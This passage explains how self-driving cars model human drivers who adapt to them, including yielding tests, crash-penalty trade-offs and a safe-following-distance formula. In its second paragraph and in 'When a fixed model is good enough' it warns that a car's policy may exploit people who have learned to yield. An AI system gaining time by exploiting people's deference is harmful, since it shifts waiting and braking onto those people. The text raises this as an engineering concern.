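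A test of yielding would also have to start again whenever an update noticeably changed how the car drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same objection to using mileage to prove safety. They estimate that a company would need to drive 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause a thousandth as many fatal accidents as human drivers, and then repeat the test after any change to the planning software. The yielding test would need far less driving, because disputes over who goes first are much more common than fatal accidents.

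Testing after people have learned could make shaping worse, because the policy that gets through traffic fastest may be the one people have learned to give way to most. To avoid choosing a policy for that reason, a company would also have to score how long other people waited and how hard they braked.

### When a fixed model is good enough

People can't adapt to a car they never recognise or meet only once. Suppose 10 per cent of encounters are with people who have adapted and now yield 30 per cent of the time, while everyone else still yields 90 per cent of the time. The average is 84 per cent, so going scores 84 points and yielding scores 62. A car with a fixed human model still chooses the action that scores highest, and would do so until adapted people made up five-sixths of encounters. The car may still be exploiting the people who yield.

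The model has to be much more accurate if the penalty for a crash is large. With a penalty of 1,000 points, going is better than yielding only if people yield to the car more than about 97 per cent of the time. If that rate falls from 98 to 96 per cent, the value of going falls from 78 points to 56, while the value of yielding falls only from 69 to 68. A car that still predicts 98 per cent will therefore go when it should yield.

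Wide safety margins reduce the need for such a precise forecast. If a car merges only into gaps so large that nobody has to brake, it doesn't matter whether people would have braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle as

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $\rho$ is the rear vehicle's reaction time and $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front one brakes no harder than $b_f$.

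Suppose a self-driving car is following another vehicle, both at 50 km/h. The self-driving car takes half a second to react, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 13.6 metres. This distance is still enough if that driver learns to brake more often or for no good reason, as long as the braking stays within the limit. If the self-driving car had to allow for the driver in front stopping instantly, it would need 25.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such extreme caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and the extra space would also make it easier for others to cut in.

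Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that engineers should model most accurately whatever most affects the safety, performance and satisfaction of an interaction. A simple model may be enough for following another car if it includes people's occasional late reactions and hard braking. Merging probably requires a model of drivers who have consistent goals, signal their intentions and make room for others according to local custom.

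Markkula and Dogar suggest working out what a model needs by asking how far engineers could simplify some part of human behaviour before the outcome of an interaction changed significantly. Memory clearly matters when the same person meets the same merging car 36 times, but may hardly matter for a visitor who meets one such car a year. Using a machine-learned model doesn't answer the question, because engineers can't tell from it which parts of behaviour are important. A neural network could reproduce recorded merges almost perfectly without any memory of earlier encounters, and engineers would never discover the missing memory by testing it on more single merges.
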